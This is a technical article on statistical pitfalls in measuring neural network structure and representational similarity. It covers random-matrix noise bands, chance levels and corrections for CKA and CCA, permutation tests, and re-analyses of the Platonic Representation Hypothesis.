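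Different fits can also give different signal counts for the same layer. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two standard methods on image classifiers. In one layer, the first method gave 226 signals and the second gave 260. In another network, the counts were 138 and 117. The choice of method matters more when the count itself is the finding than it did for compressing the second network, where both methods gave an accuracy of 76.3%.

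*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counted outliers in 11 language models. For square matrices, it estimated the noise variance as half the median squared singular value, which gives only about a third of the true variance when the matrix is pure noise. With the standard formula for the upper edge, 31% of the singular values of a pure-noise matrix would then count as outliers, or about 1,290 out of 4,096. The reported averages for the attention matrices of LLaMA-2 7B range from 1,392 to 1,519, so noise alone may account for most of these outliers.

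The same problem affects a comparison between models. In LLaMA-3 8B, several query heads share each set of value weights, and value matrices average 219 outliers, compared with 1,392 in LLaMA-2. Dewage and colleagues infer that shared value matrices are less structured. But sharing also reduces the matrix to 1,024 × 4,096, and by the same calculation pure noise of that shape would produce only about 140 outliers. The count is about 8% above the noise level in LLaMA-2 and more than 50% above it in LLaMA-3, which if anything suggests that the shared matrices are more structured.

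### Inside the band is not the same as noise

Even with the right noise level, a singular value inside the band may carry information. The detection threshold implies this, because a signal of strength 0.5 in the 768 × 3,072 matrix is almost undetectable in the leading singular value or its vectors. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random, a perfect copy will pass every test of randomness, even though its weights are exactly what it had to learn.

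They also found a milder case in practice. They rescaled a network's outputs so that it learned to classify images with only tiny changes to its weights. It reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer barely changed. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3%, so about eight percentage points depended on changes that were barely visible in the spectrum.

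A network can also depend on weights that were never learned. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of an image classifier at their random initial values and trained only the later layers. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained one. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of both networks. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing because its later layers had adapted to the exact output of the first two.

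This affects how to interpret similar experiments on language models. Dewage and colleagues removed randomly chosen singular values from below their threshold. If the threshold is too low, these values lie well inside the band. In LLaMA-2 7B, removing the same number of these values as there were outliers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-3 8B, removing 7,013 of the 32,768 singular values in the value matrices lowered it from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is about chance. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the band contains secondary learned structure. The drops in accuracy show that the models need these singular values, but not that the values were learned, because the frozen layers show that a network can also need weights that training never changed.

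When the initial weights are available, subtracting them is a better test of what training added. Thamm and colleagues recommend this for networks whose weights change little, and found that the difference had a random part and a few directions that carried relevant information. Subtraction helps because the detection threshold is proportional to the noise level. If the random part of the change had a standard deviation of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the threshold in the 768 × 3,072 matrix would fall from 0.78 to 0.078, and a signal of strength 0.5 would be easy to detect.

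## Chance levels when comparing two sets of activations

When researchers compare activations instead of weights, the chance level also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose two models each have 4,096 units (coordinates of the activation vector) and process the same 1,024 inputs. If their activations are isotropic and unrelated, ordinary CKA still averages about 0.8 and canonical correlation analysis gives a perfect score, but the overlap between nearest neighbours averages only about 0.01.

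### How the scores work

Let X be a table with n rows, one for each input, and d_x columns, one for each unit of the first model. Y is the matching table for the d_y units of the second model. In both tables, subtract each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks with linear CKA:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

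The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one model and every unit of the other. The same score can be computed from pairs of inputs. The n × n matrix XXᵀ holds the dot products between the first model's activations for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ holds those for the second model. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, flattened into vectors. It equals 1 when the models arrange the inputs identically, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

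Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's units and a weighted sum of the second model's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this to find more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations within these pairs are called canonical correlations, and they are usually summarized by their average or the average of their squares.

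The main metric in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, it finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in each model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, so it does not depend on exact distances.

### Why unrelated activations have a high CKA

Suppose that all units in both models are independent and have variance 1. The measured covariance between a unit of one model and a unit of the other averages zero, but it is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y such pairs, so the cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1) satisfies

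E‖C‖_F² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides this by the size of each model's own covariance matrix. For d normally distributed units, the squared norm of that matrix averages d(n + d)/(n − 1). About d of this comes from the variances on the diagonal, and the rest comes mostly from chance covariances between different units. When both models have width d, the ratio of these averages is

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

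With n = 1,024 and d = 4,096, the chance level is 4,096/5,120 = 0.8. For unequal widths, it is √(d_x·d_y / ((n + d_x)(n + d_y))). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for large random matrices. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of two unrelated sets of activations with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, where CKA was 0.976, the value the formula predicts.

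The score is high because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When units far outnumber inputs, the dot products between activation vectors for different inputs are small compared with the dot product of each vector with itself. The two n × n tables of dot products are then each close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so they are similar whatever the models represent.

Real similarity doesn't remove this inflation. If the activations are normally distributed and both models have the same chance level, the same calculation gives

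measured CKA ≈ chance level + (1 − chance level) × true CKA

At a chance level of 0.8, a true CKA of 0.25 gives a measured CKA of 0.85, and a true CKA of 0.5 gives 0.9. Wide models therefore look more alike than they are, and differences in CKA between pairs of models shrink to a fifth of their true size. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

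### The chance level for anisotropic activations

For anisotropic activations, the effective dimension replaces d in the formula. If both models have an effective dimension of ten, roughly what Oskin measured in the middle layers of small transformers, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is 10/1,034, or about 0.01. Width affects the chance level only by raising the effective dimension, which it seems to do in image models. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 images, and the upper end of the chance range, which they found by shuffling the images, rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

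Researchers don't need to know the true effective dimension to find the average chance score. Let r_x and r_y be the participation ratios of the two sets of activations, computed from the same n inputs as the CKA. If one averages CKA over every possible way of shuffling the inputs of one model, the result is exactly

√(r_x·r_y) / (n − 1)

The sample participation ratio is the right one to use here, even though it is lower than the true one. With 4,096 isotropic units and 1,024 inputs, the sample ratio is about 818, and 818/1,023 is again 0.8.

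The effective dimension may also explain a result from Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures hardly changed the ordinary CKA, but replacing the recordings with random numbers did, even when the random numbers had the same mean and standard deviation at each location in the brain. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA partly responds to a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is that shuffling preserves the correlations between locations, and therefore the effective dimension. Independent random numbers have no such correlations, so their effective dimension and chance level are much higher.

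### Perfect correlations without any relation

CCA has an even higher chance level than CKA. Each unit's n activations, once centered to mean zero, form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The units of each model span a subspace, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, so the earlier result for random subspaces applies. For independent activations, the squared correlations add up to d_x·d_y/(n − 1) on average, and their mean is the larger width divided by n − 1.

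Two subspaces must share directions if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space containing them. So when d_x + d_y exceeds n − 1, at least d_x + d_y − (n − 1) of the canonical correlations equal 1. If either model has n − 1 units or more, all of the correlations equal 1. With 1,024 inputs and two models of 768 units each, at least 513 of the 768 correlations equal 1. With 4,096 units per model, each model's activations span the entire space, so every correlation equals 1.

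Wachter's law describes the correlations that aren't forced to be 1. Let α be the smaller width divided by n − 1, and β the larger width divided by n − 1. When α + β is less than 1, the squared correlations of large independent data sets fill a band from λ₋ to λ₊, with

λ± = (√(β(1 − α)) ± √(α(1 − β)))²

and density

f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πα·x(1 − x))

*Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) illustrates the law with 500 samples of 100 variables in one set and 150 in the other, all independent. Here α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, so the sample correlations range from about 0.12 to 0.86, although every true correlation is zero. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) shows that the upper edge is below 1 whenever α + β is. When both models have fewer than n − 1 units but α + β is greater than 1, the correlations below 1 follow the same law with 1 − α and 1 − β in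 place of α and β. In the example with 768 units, the other 255 correlations reach about 0.87.

Anisotropy doesn't lower these chance levels. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that for normally distributed data, the chance distribution doesn't depend on the covariances within each set, provided that no unit is an exact linear combination of others. This is because invertible linear transformations don't change CCA scores, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the dominant one. Kornblith and colleagues show that no score with this invariance can distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. This was one of their main reasons for proposing CKA.

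Two variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA keeps only the leading principal components before computing the correlations. Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level hardly depends on width when the number of components is fixed. With 20 components and 1,024 inputs, the mean squared correlation is about 0.02 by chance, although the largest correlation is about 0.28. The original version of SVCCA keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, so wider models may keep more components and have a higher chance level. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that involve the dominant directions. The weighting doesn't help when nearly all the correlations are perfect, and the chance level approaches 1 once the width reaches the number of inputs.

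The plain average of the canonical correlations can mislead in the opposite direction. Gröger and colleagues report that its chance level peaks when d is about n and then falls as n/d. Dividing the sum of n − 1 perfect correlations by the number of units, d, would produce the same pattern, so the fall doesn't mean that CCA has become more reliable.

### Neighbour overlap

If two sets of activations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore

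k / (n − 1)

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. It doesn't depend on the width of either model or on how the variance is distributed, because its derivation uses only the ranking of the distances.

The spread is also small. A formula from Gröger and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.031 for the overlap of a single input. If the inputs were independent, the average over all 1,024 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. Because the inputs serve as each other's neighbours, they aren't quite independent, and the true spread may be somewhat larger.

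The chance level depends on k and n, so scores are comparable only when both are the same. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the overlap reaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set, because every other input is then a neighbour in both models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, and the highest score it reported was 0.16. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but it means the models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. The paper leaves open whether this counts as strong alignment.

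### Correcting CKA for a limited number of inputs

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bias in CKA to two kinds of self-comparison. The formula compares each input with itself, and its denominator also compares each unit with itself.

An estimator that Le Song and others published in 2012 removes the comparisons between an input and itself. Let K and L be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The estimator replaces the numerator of CKA with

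(1 / (n(n − 3))) · [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·**1**ᵀKL**1** / (n − 2)]

The first term compares the two tables using only pairs of different inputs. The other two terms account for subtracting the means without reintroducing self-comparisons. The denominator of the corrected CKA uses the same expression, once comparing K with itself and once comparing L with itself. The corrected CKA can be slightly negative.

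Murphy and colleagues tested this version by comparing a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. Over this range, the formula for unequal widths gives a chance level for ordinary CKA that rises from 0.07 to 0.71, while the corrected score stayed at zero. In the brain data, the corrected score was zero when the pictures were shuffled. When they were correctly matched, it was positive for the fMRI recordings. It also reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble the early layers of image classifiers and later areas resemble later layers. For recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, it was zero even with matched pictures, although ordinary CKA had suggested a similarity. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, the correction lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

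For independent activations, corrected CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n for n inputs, regardless of width. Extreme values are more common when the effective dimension is low. With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.0014, so a corrected CKA of 0.02 would be far outside the chance range but still represent very little similarity.

The correction matters less for real language models than the isotropic formula suggests. Tang and colleagues examined REEF, a method that uses CKA on 200 inputs to detect whether one language model derives from another, and which treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. They applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models:

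| Pairs of models | Average ordinary CKA | Average corrected CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two versions of the same model | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated models | 0.718 | 0.646 |

Under the formula for measured CKA, both rows imply a chance level of about 0.2, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 50. Isotropic activations with 4,096 units would have a chance level of 0.95.

REEF's cut-off still didn't work after the bias was corrected, because unrelated models averaged 0.646. One base model was closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). The correction removes similarity that arises from having too few inputs, but not similarity that arises because models learned from similar data or process the same inputs. Processing the same inputs makes even untrained networks similar.

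### Correcting CKA for a limited number of units

Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, and this biases CKA downward. The denominator compares each recorded neuron with itself, which makes it too large. The numerator has no such terms when the two sets contain different neurons. Chun and colleagues show that the input-corrected score is then the true CKA multiplied by approximately

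1 / √((1 + (γ_x − 1)/d_x)(1 + (γ_y − 1)/d_y))

where γ_x and γ_y are the effective dimensions of the full populations, and d_x and d_y are the numbers of recorded units. In one simulation, two samples of 200 units came from the same population with an effective dimension of 300. The true CKA was 1, but the formula gives an input-corrected score of only 0.40. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, find that small samples of neurons lower CCA as well.

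Chun and colleagues argue that Murphy and colleagues' test with random tables couldn't have revealed this problem. The true similarity in that test was zero, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A correct chance level therefore doesn't guarantee that higher scores are comparable.

The paper's own estimator leaves out comparisons of a unit with itself and of an input with itself. It recovered the true value of 1 in the simulation. The paper also tests it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, where two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of one animal should give a CKA of about 1. The older versions gave values well below 1 that changed with the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for an early visual area, 0.45 for an intermediate one and 0.3 for a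 late one.

This second correction is often unsuitable for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit in a layer. Gröger and colleagues tried it on simulated activations made of a shared signal and independent noise. The resulting score stayed near its maximum regardless of model width, far above the input-corrected score. This is probably because it estimates the similarity of two infinitely large populations, in which noise that is independent between units would average out. That estimate is sensible when researchers have only a sample of neurons, but the input-corrected score is better for measuring how similar two particular layers are, including their noise.

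Both corrections leave some bias because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that combines the same three quantities by addition and subtraction instead of division, and whose square can be estimated without bias. The estimate's typical error depends on the numbers of inputs and units but not on the complexity of the inputs. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when one model's activations are rescaled, so researchers have to choose a common scale first.

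### Comparing models of different widths

The table gives chance levels for two isotropic models of equal width and 1,024 inputs. The last column shows how many inputs would lower the chance level to 0.05.

| Score | 768 units | 4,096 units | Inputs needed at 4,096 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear CKA | 0.43 | 0.80 | about 78,000 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.75 | 1 | about 82,000 |
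| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 201 |
| Input-corrected CKA | about 0 | about 0 | no minimum beyond the 4 that the formula requires |

Neighbour overlap and input-corrected CKA scores can be compared across networks of different widths if the inputs are the same and the researcher has recorded every unit. Ordinary CKA and CCA scores can be compared this way only if there are many more inputs than units. SVCCA scores can be compared if the researcher keeps the same number of components for every model.

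The chance level of ordinary CKA, d/(n + d), falls below 0.05 when n is more than 19 times d, or about 15,000 inputs for 768 isotropic units. With an effective dimension of 50, as the REEF comparison suggests, about 950 inputs would be enough. CCA needs slightly more than 20 inputs per unit to bring its mean squared correlation below 0.05, and a low effective dimension doesn't reduce this number. Bringing its largest correlation below 0.05 would take about 1,600 inputs per unit.

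The correction can be necessary even with large samples. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 inputs. If the activations were isotropic, the chance level of ordinary CKA between two of the wider layers would be 0.08. The paper used the input-corrected version, which gave shuffled pairs scores of at most 0.00054.

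## Permutation tests and the correction for searching over layers

A permutation test finds the chance level of a similarity score by shuffling how inputs are paired between two models and recomputing the score. It needs no formula for the chance level, so it works for any score, and it can correct for a search over layers. Gröger and colleagues used it to re-examine the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. The trend toward shared neighbourhoods remained, but the trend toward a shared overall geometry became much weaker. Part of the weakening may come from how the correction handles different layers.

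### The algorithm

Suppose that two models have processed the same n inputs. The test has five steps:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing, in which row i of both activation tables belongs to input i.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table.
3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled scores.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / (K + 1).

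For example, suppose two models with one unit each process four inputs. The first model's activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second model's are 1, 2, 4 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders of the second list give a correlation of at least 0.8, namely the perfect match and the three orders that swap two consecutive numbers. The p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17, so a correlation of 0.8 on four inputs is weak evidence of a relation.

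Larger samples have too many possible orders to test every one, so researchers draw K orders at random. Eighty data points have about 7 × 10^118 orders, according to *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods*. If three of K = 19 random orders in the example scored at least 0.8, the p-value would be (1 + 3)/(19 + 1) = 0.2.

The added 1 counts the true pairing as one of the possible orders. Without it, the p-value is zero whenever no shuffle reaches the true score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, found that many software packages omit the 1, which understates p-values by about 1/K. If two models are unrelated, the true pairing still scores higher than all 99 shuffles one time in a hundred, so the correct p-value for that result is 0.01. A p-value of zero is especially harmful when there are many tests, because it remains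 significant after any correction for multiple testing.

With K shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), or about 0.002 for 500 shuffles. Strong and moderate relations can both reach this minimum, so we can't rank them by p-value.

### Exchangeability

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models are unrelated, the true pairing is statistically no different from a shuffled one. The true score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds however the score works. If unrelated activations have a CKA of 0.8, for example, the shuffled pairs will also score about 0.8. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* credits Fisher as a pioneer of such tests, which don't require normally distributed data.

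Exchangeability fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains ten near-identical versions of each of 100 photographs, and we measure the fraction of each image's nine nearest neighbours that two unrelated models share. In both models, these neighbours are the other versions of the same photograph, so the overlap is 1. Shuffling individual images separates the versions, and the overlap drops to about 9/999, or 0.009. The test then gives the lowest possible p-value, even though the models are similar only in placing near-copies close together.

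For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. If we shuffle whole photographs and keep their ten versions together, every shuffle in the example also scores 1, so the p-value is also 1. If the groups are texts in ten languages, shuffling only within groups would instead test whether two models agree on anything beyond the separation of the languages.

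Shuffling whole groups leaves fewer possible orders. Four groups have only 24, however many inputs they contain, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24.

Data recorded in sequence also violate exchangeability. Successive brain scans of one person can resemble each other, in which case *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* advises treating people, not scans, as exchangeable. Activations for neighbouring tokens have the same problem, which researchers can avoid by shuffling whole texts rather than individual tokens.

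### Correcting for many tests

Suppose we compare activations for the 9,504 pairs of attention heads from different layers of GPT-2 small. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%. Each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/9,504, or about 0.000005, to count as significant. A permutation test cannot produce a p-value this small with fewer than about 190,000 shuffles.

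A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / number of tests. That p-value and all lower ones count as significant. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% for independent tests and for some positively dependent ones.

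The maxT procedure, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, limits the probability of any false positive but needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni. For each shuffle, we compute the scores of all 9,504 pairs and keep only the highest. The corrected p-value of a pair is

(1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least as high as the pair's own score) / (K + 1)

*Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) presented permutation tests as a way to handle the thousands of simultaneous tests in a brain scan. The correction works because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest score passes the cut-off, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains.

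| Method | What it limits to 5% | Requirement for 9,504 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | probability of any false positive | at least 190,079 shuffles |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | expected share of false positives among findings | with 999 shuffles, it reports either no pairs or at least 191 |
| maxT | probability of any false positive | with 999 shuffles, a pair must beat the 51st highest of 1,000 maxima |

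The 1,000 maxima in the last row include the one from the true pairing, following the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*.

The maxT procedure also accounts for correlation between tests. For 100 tests with normally distributed scores, the Bonferroni cut-off is 3.29 standard deviations above chance. The maxT cut-off is 3.28 if the tests are independent, but it falls to 1.64, the cut-off for a single test, if all 100 are copies of one test.

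When the tests compare layers of two models, every layer of the shuffled model must receive the same shuffle. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their chance scores rise and fall together. Separate shuffles would destroy this dependence. With 100 identical layers, they would raise the cut-off from 1.64 to 3.28 standard deviations, and real relations could go undetected. They would also invalidate the exchangeability argument, because the shuffled layers would no longer have their inputs in the same order, whereas the layers of a real model do.

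When layer pairs have different chance levels, maxT remains valid but can miss real relations. The highest shuffled score then usually comes from the pairs with the highest chance level, and every other pair has to exceed it. If one pair scores 0.2 by chance, another pair with a chance level of 0.05 and an unshuffled score of 0.15 will fail the test. One remedy is to express each score in standard deviations from its own shuffled mean before taking the maximum.

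### Turning the threshold into a score

Alongside the p-value, Gröger and colleagues calculate an effect size:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

Here s is the true score and s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. The threshold τ marks the top 5% of the true and shuffled scores combined, so with 200 shuffles it is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores. A raw score of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.8 gives a calibrated score of 0.5, and so does a raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.1. When researchers search over layers, s is the best score over all layer pairs, and τ is computed from the best score in each shuffle.

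Gröger and colleagues tested the method on synthetic activations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. When the two sets of activations were independent, the raw scores of most measures rose with width, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. False positives occurred in at most about 5% of tests, including with heavy-tailed data. When the two sets shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

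One test of the correction for searching used pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw CKA between layers rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated score didn't. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best result still inflated the score, so every shuffle has to repeat the search over layers.

The thresholds stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and the team recommends at least 200. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card, because each shuffle only reorders an existing table of similarities.

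### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that larger vision and language models match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar, although one type processes images and the other text.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs, and took the best score over all layer pairs. They then ranked the language models by capability and correlated this ranking with the scores:

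| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Input-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations matches another after the rotation that best aligns them. Neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level is the same for every layer and model.

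All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level by both CKA and neighbour overlap, most of them with a p-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can produce. The team controlled the false discovery rate. No pair could have passed a Bonferroni correction, which would have required p-values below 0.00025. The models therefore share some overall geometry, and the dispute is whether they share more of it as they improve.

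Based on these results, the team proposed that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true.

Gröger and colleagues add that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA that counts only very small distances showed no alignment after calibration for many pairs of models. This test is weak because, at the narrowest setting, two vectors at a distance of 1 have a similarity of e^(−50), so nearly every pair of different inputs contributes nothing to the score. The raw score is therefore close to 1 for any two models, and a real match in distances would be hard to detect.

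### What a correlation of 0.45 shows

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in CKA associated with capability. Calibration reduced this share from 74% to 20%, removing most of the trend.

It is hard to say whether the remaining correlation of 0.45 differs from zero. The 204 pairs are not independent, because they include only 12 language models. If they were independent, 0.45 would be more than six standard errors above zero, but among 12 independent points a correlation at least this far from zero arises by chance about one time in seven. The result is therefore compatible with a weaker convergence in overall geometry or with none. A suitable permutation test would shuffle the capability ranks among the 12 language models and keep each model's 17 scores together.

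The result for input-corrected CKA looks more decisive but is puzzling. Chance scores for this measure are already very close to zero, so subtracting a threshold should hardly affect its trend unless the true scores are also very low.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 187 pairs with a partly different set of language models. The correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.40 for linear CKA, moved only from 0.37 to 0.36 for input-corrected CKA, and stayed at 0.51 for neighbour overlap. The extra loss for linear CKA had a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.24, so the replication doesn't establish that calibration affects CKA more than neighbour overlap. The replication did not include LLaMA-65B, and the source of the disagreement is still unknown.

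### Whether calibrated scores are comparable across models

Rescaling CKA by the chance level makes sense because, when two models have the same chance level c, subtracting c from the measured CKA and dividing by 1 − c approximately recovers the true value. The threshold τ is usually close to c.

The recovery fails when the chance levels differ. If each model compared with an equally complex one would have chance levels c_x and c_y, the earlier formula for measured CKA becomes

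measured CKA ≈ √(c_x·c_y) + √((1 − c_x)(1 − c_y)) × true CKA

If c_x = 0.8, c_y = 0.2 and the true CKA is 0.5, the chance level is 0.4 and the measured CKA is 0.6. The calibrated score is then about (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.33. If c_x and c_y were equal, the same true CKA would give a calibrated score of 0.5. So calibrated scores can differ between pairs of models that are equally similar.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated a larger problem with searching over layers. When chance levels differ between layer pairs, the threshold follows the pair with the highest chance level, even if the best true score comes from another pair. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the average best CKA with the vision models rose from 0.336 for the smallest model to 0.384 for the largest. The average threshold rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184, so subtracting it removed the trend. But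 these thresholds mostly came from the first two layers of the language models, while most of the best scores came from the last tenth of their layers. The thresholds for the best-scoring layer pairs stayed between 0.107 and 0.121, and subtracting those preserved most of the trend.

The number of layer pairs mattered much less than in the synthetic tests. The average best shuffled score was only 0.00006 above the highest chance level of any single layer pair.

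The next table gives the trend in the score with model size in four families. A trend of 1 means the score rises with every increase in size for all vision models, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Linear CKA, best layers | The same, calibrated | Input-corrected CKA, best layers | Input-corrected CKA, last layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ (5 models) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
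| LLaMA-1 (3 models) | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 models) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Pythia (7 models) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The input-corrected columns are the most informative because they avoid unequal chance levels. In the last layers, similarity rises with size in all four families. In the best layers, it falls for LLaMA-1, and the calibrated trend stays negative even after subtracting the threshold of the best-scoring layer pair. So the choice of threshold doesn't explain every loss. With only three models, even a perfect trend has a p-value of 1/6. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

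The results also depend on how the activations are prepared. All these analyses limit extreme coordinates before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues didn't limit extreme coordinates, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for linear CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A permutation test can't reveal this problem, because it applies the same preparation to the true and shuffled pairs.

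Calibrated scores are better than raw CKA for comparing models of different widths, but they don't put the models on a common scale. For a claim about trends, it is safer to choose the layers in advance and use a score with the same chance level for every model.

### How local is the agreement?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all distances and depends on their size, while neighbour overlap covers only short distances and ignores their exact size. To separate these differences, they compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common rose with capability, even after the same calibration. The trend weakened when they also required the shared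 links to have similar lengths. They conclude that models converge in their global structure but much less in their distances.

The spanning tree is less global than it appears because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but without a clear trend in size.

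Neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between a vision and a language model at k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 inputs to 0.008 on 15 million. With more inputs, the nearest neighbour of a given image or caption is a closer match in each model, but it is no longer the same one in both. The overlap still grew from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly constant if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and they attribute at least part of the fall to a fixed k covering shorter distances in a larger set.

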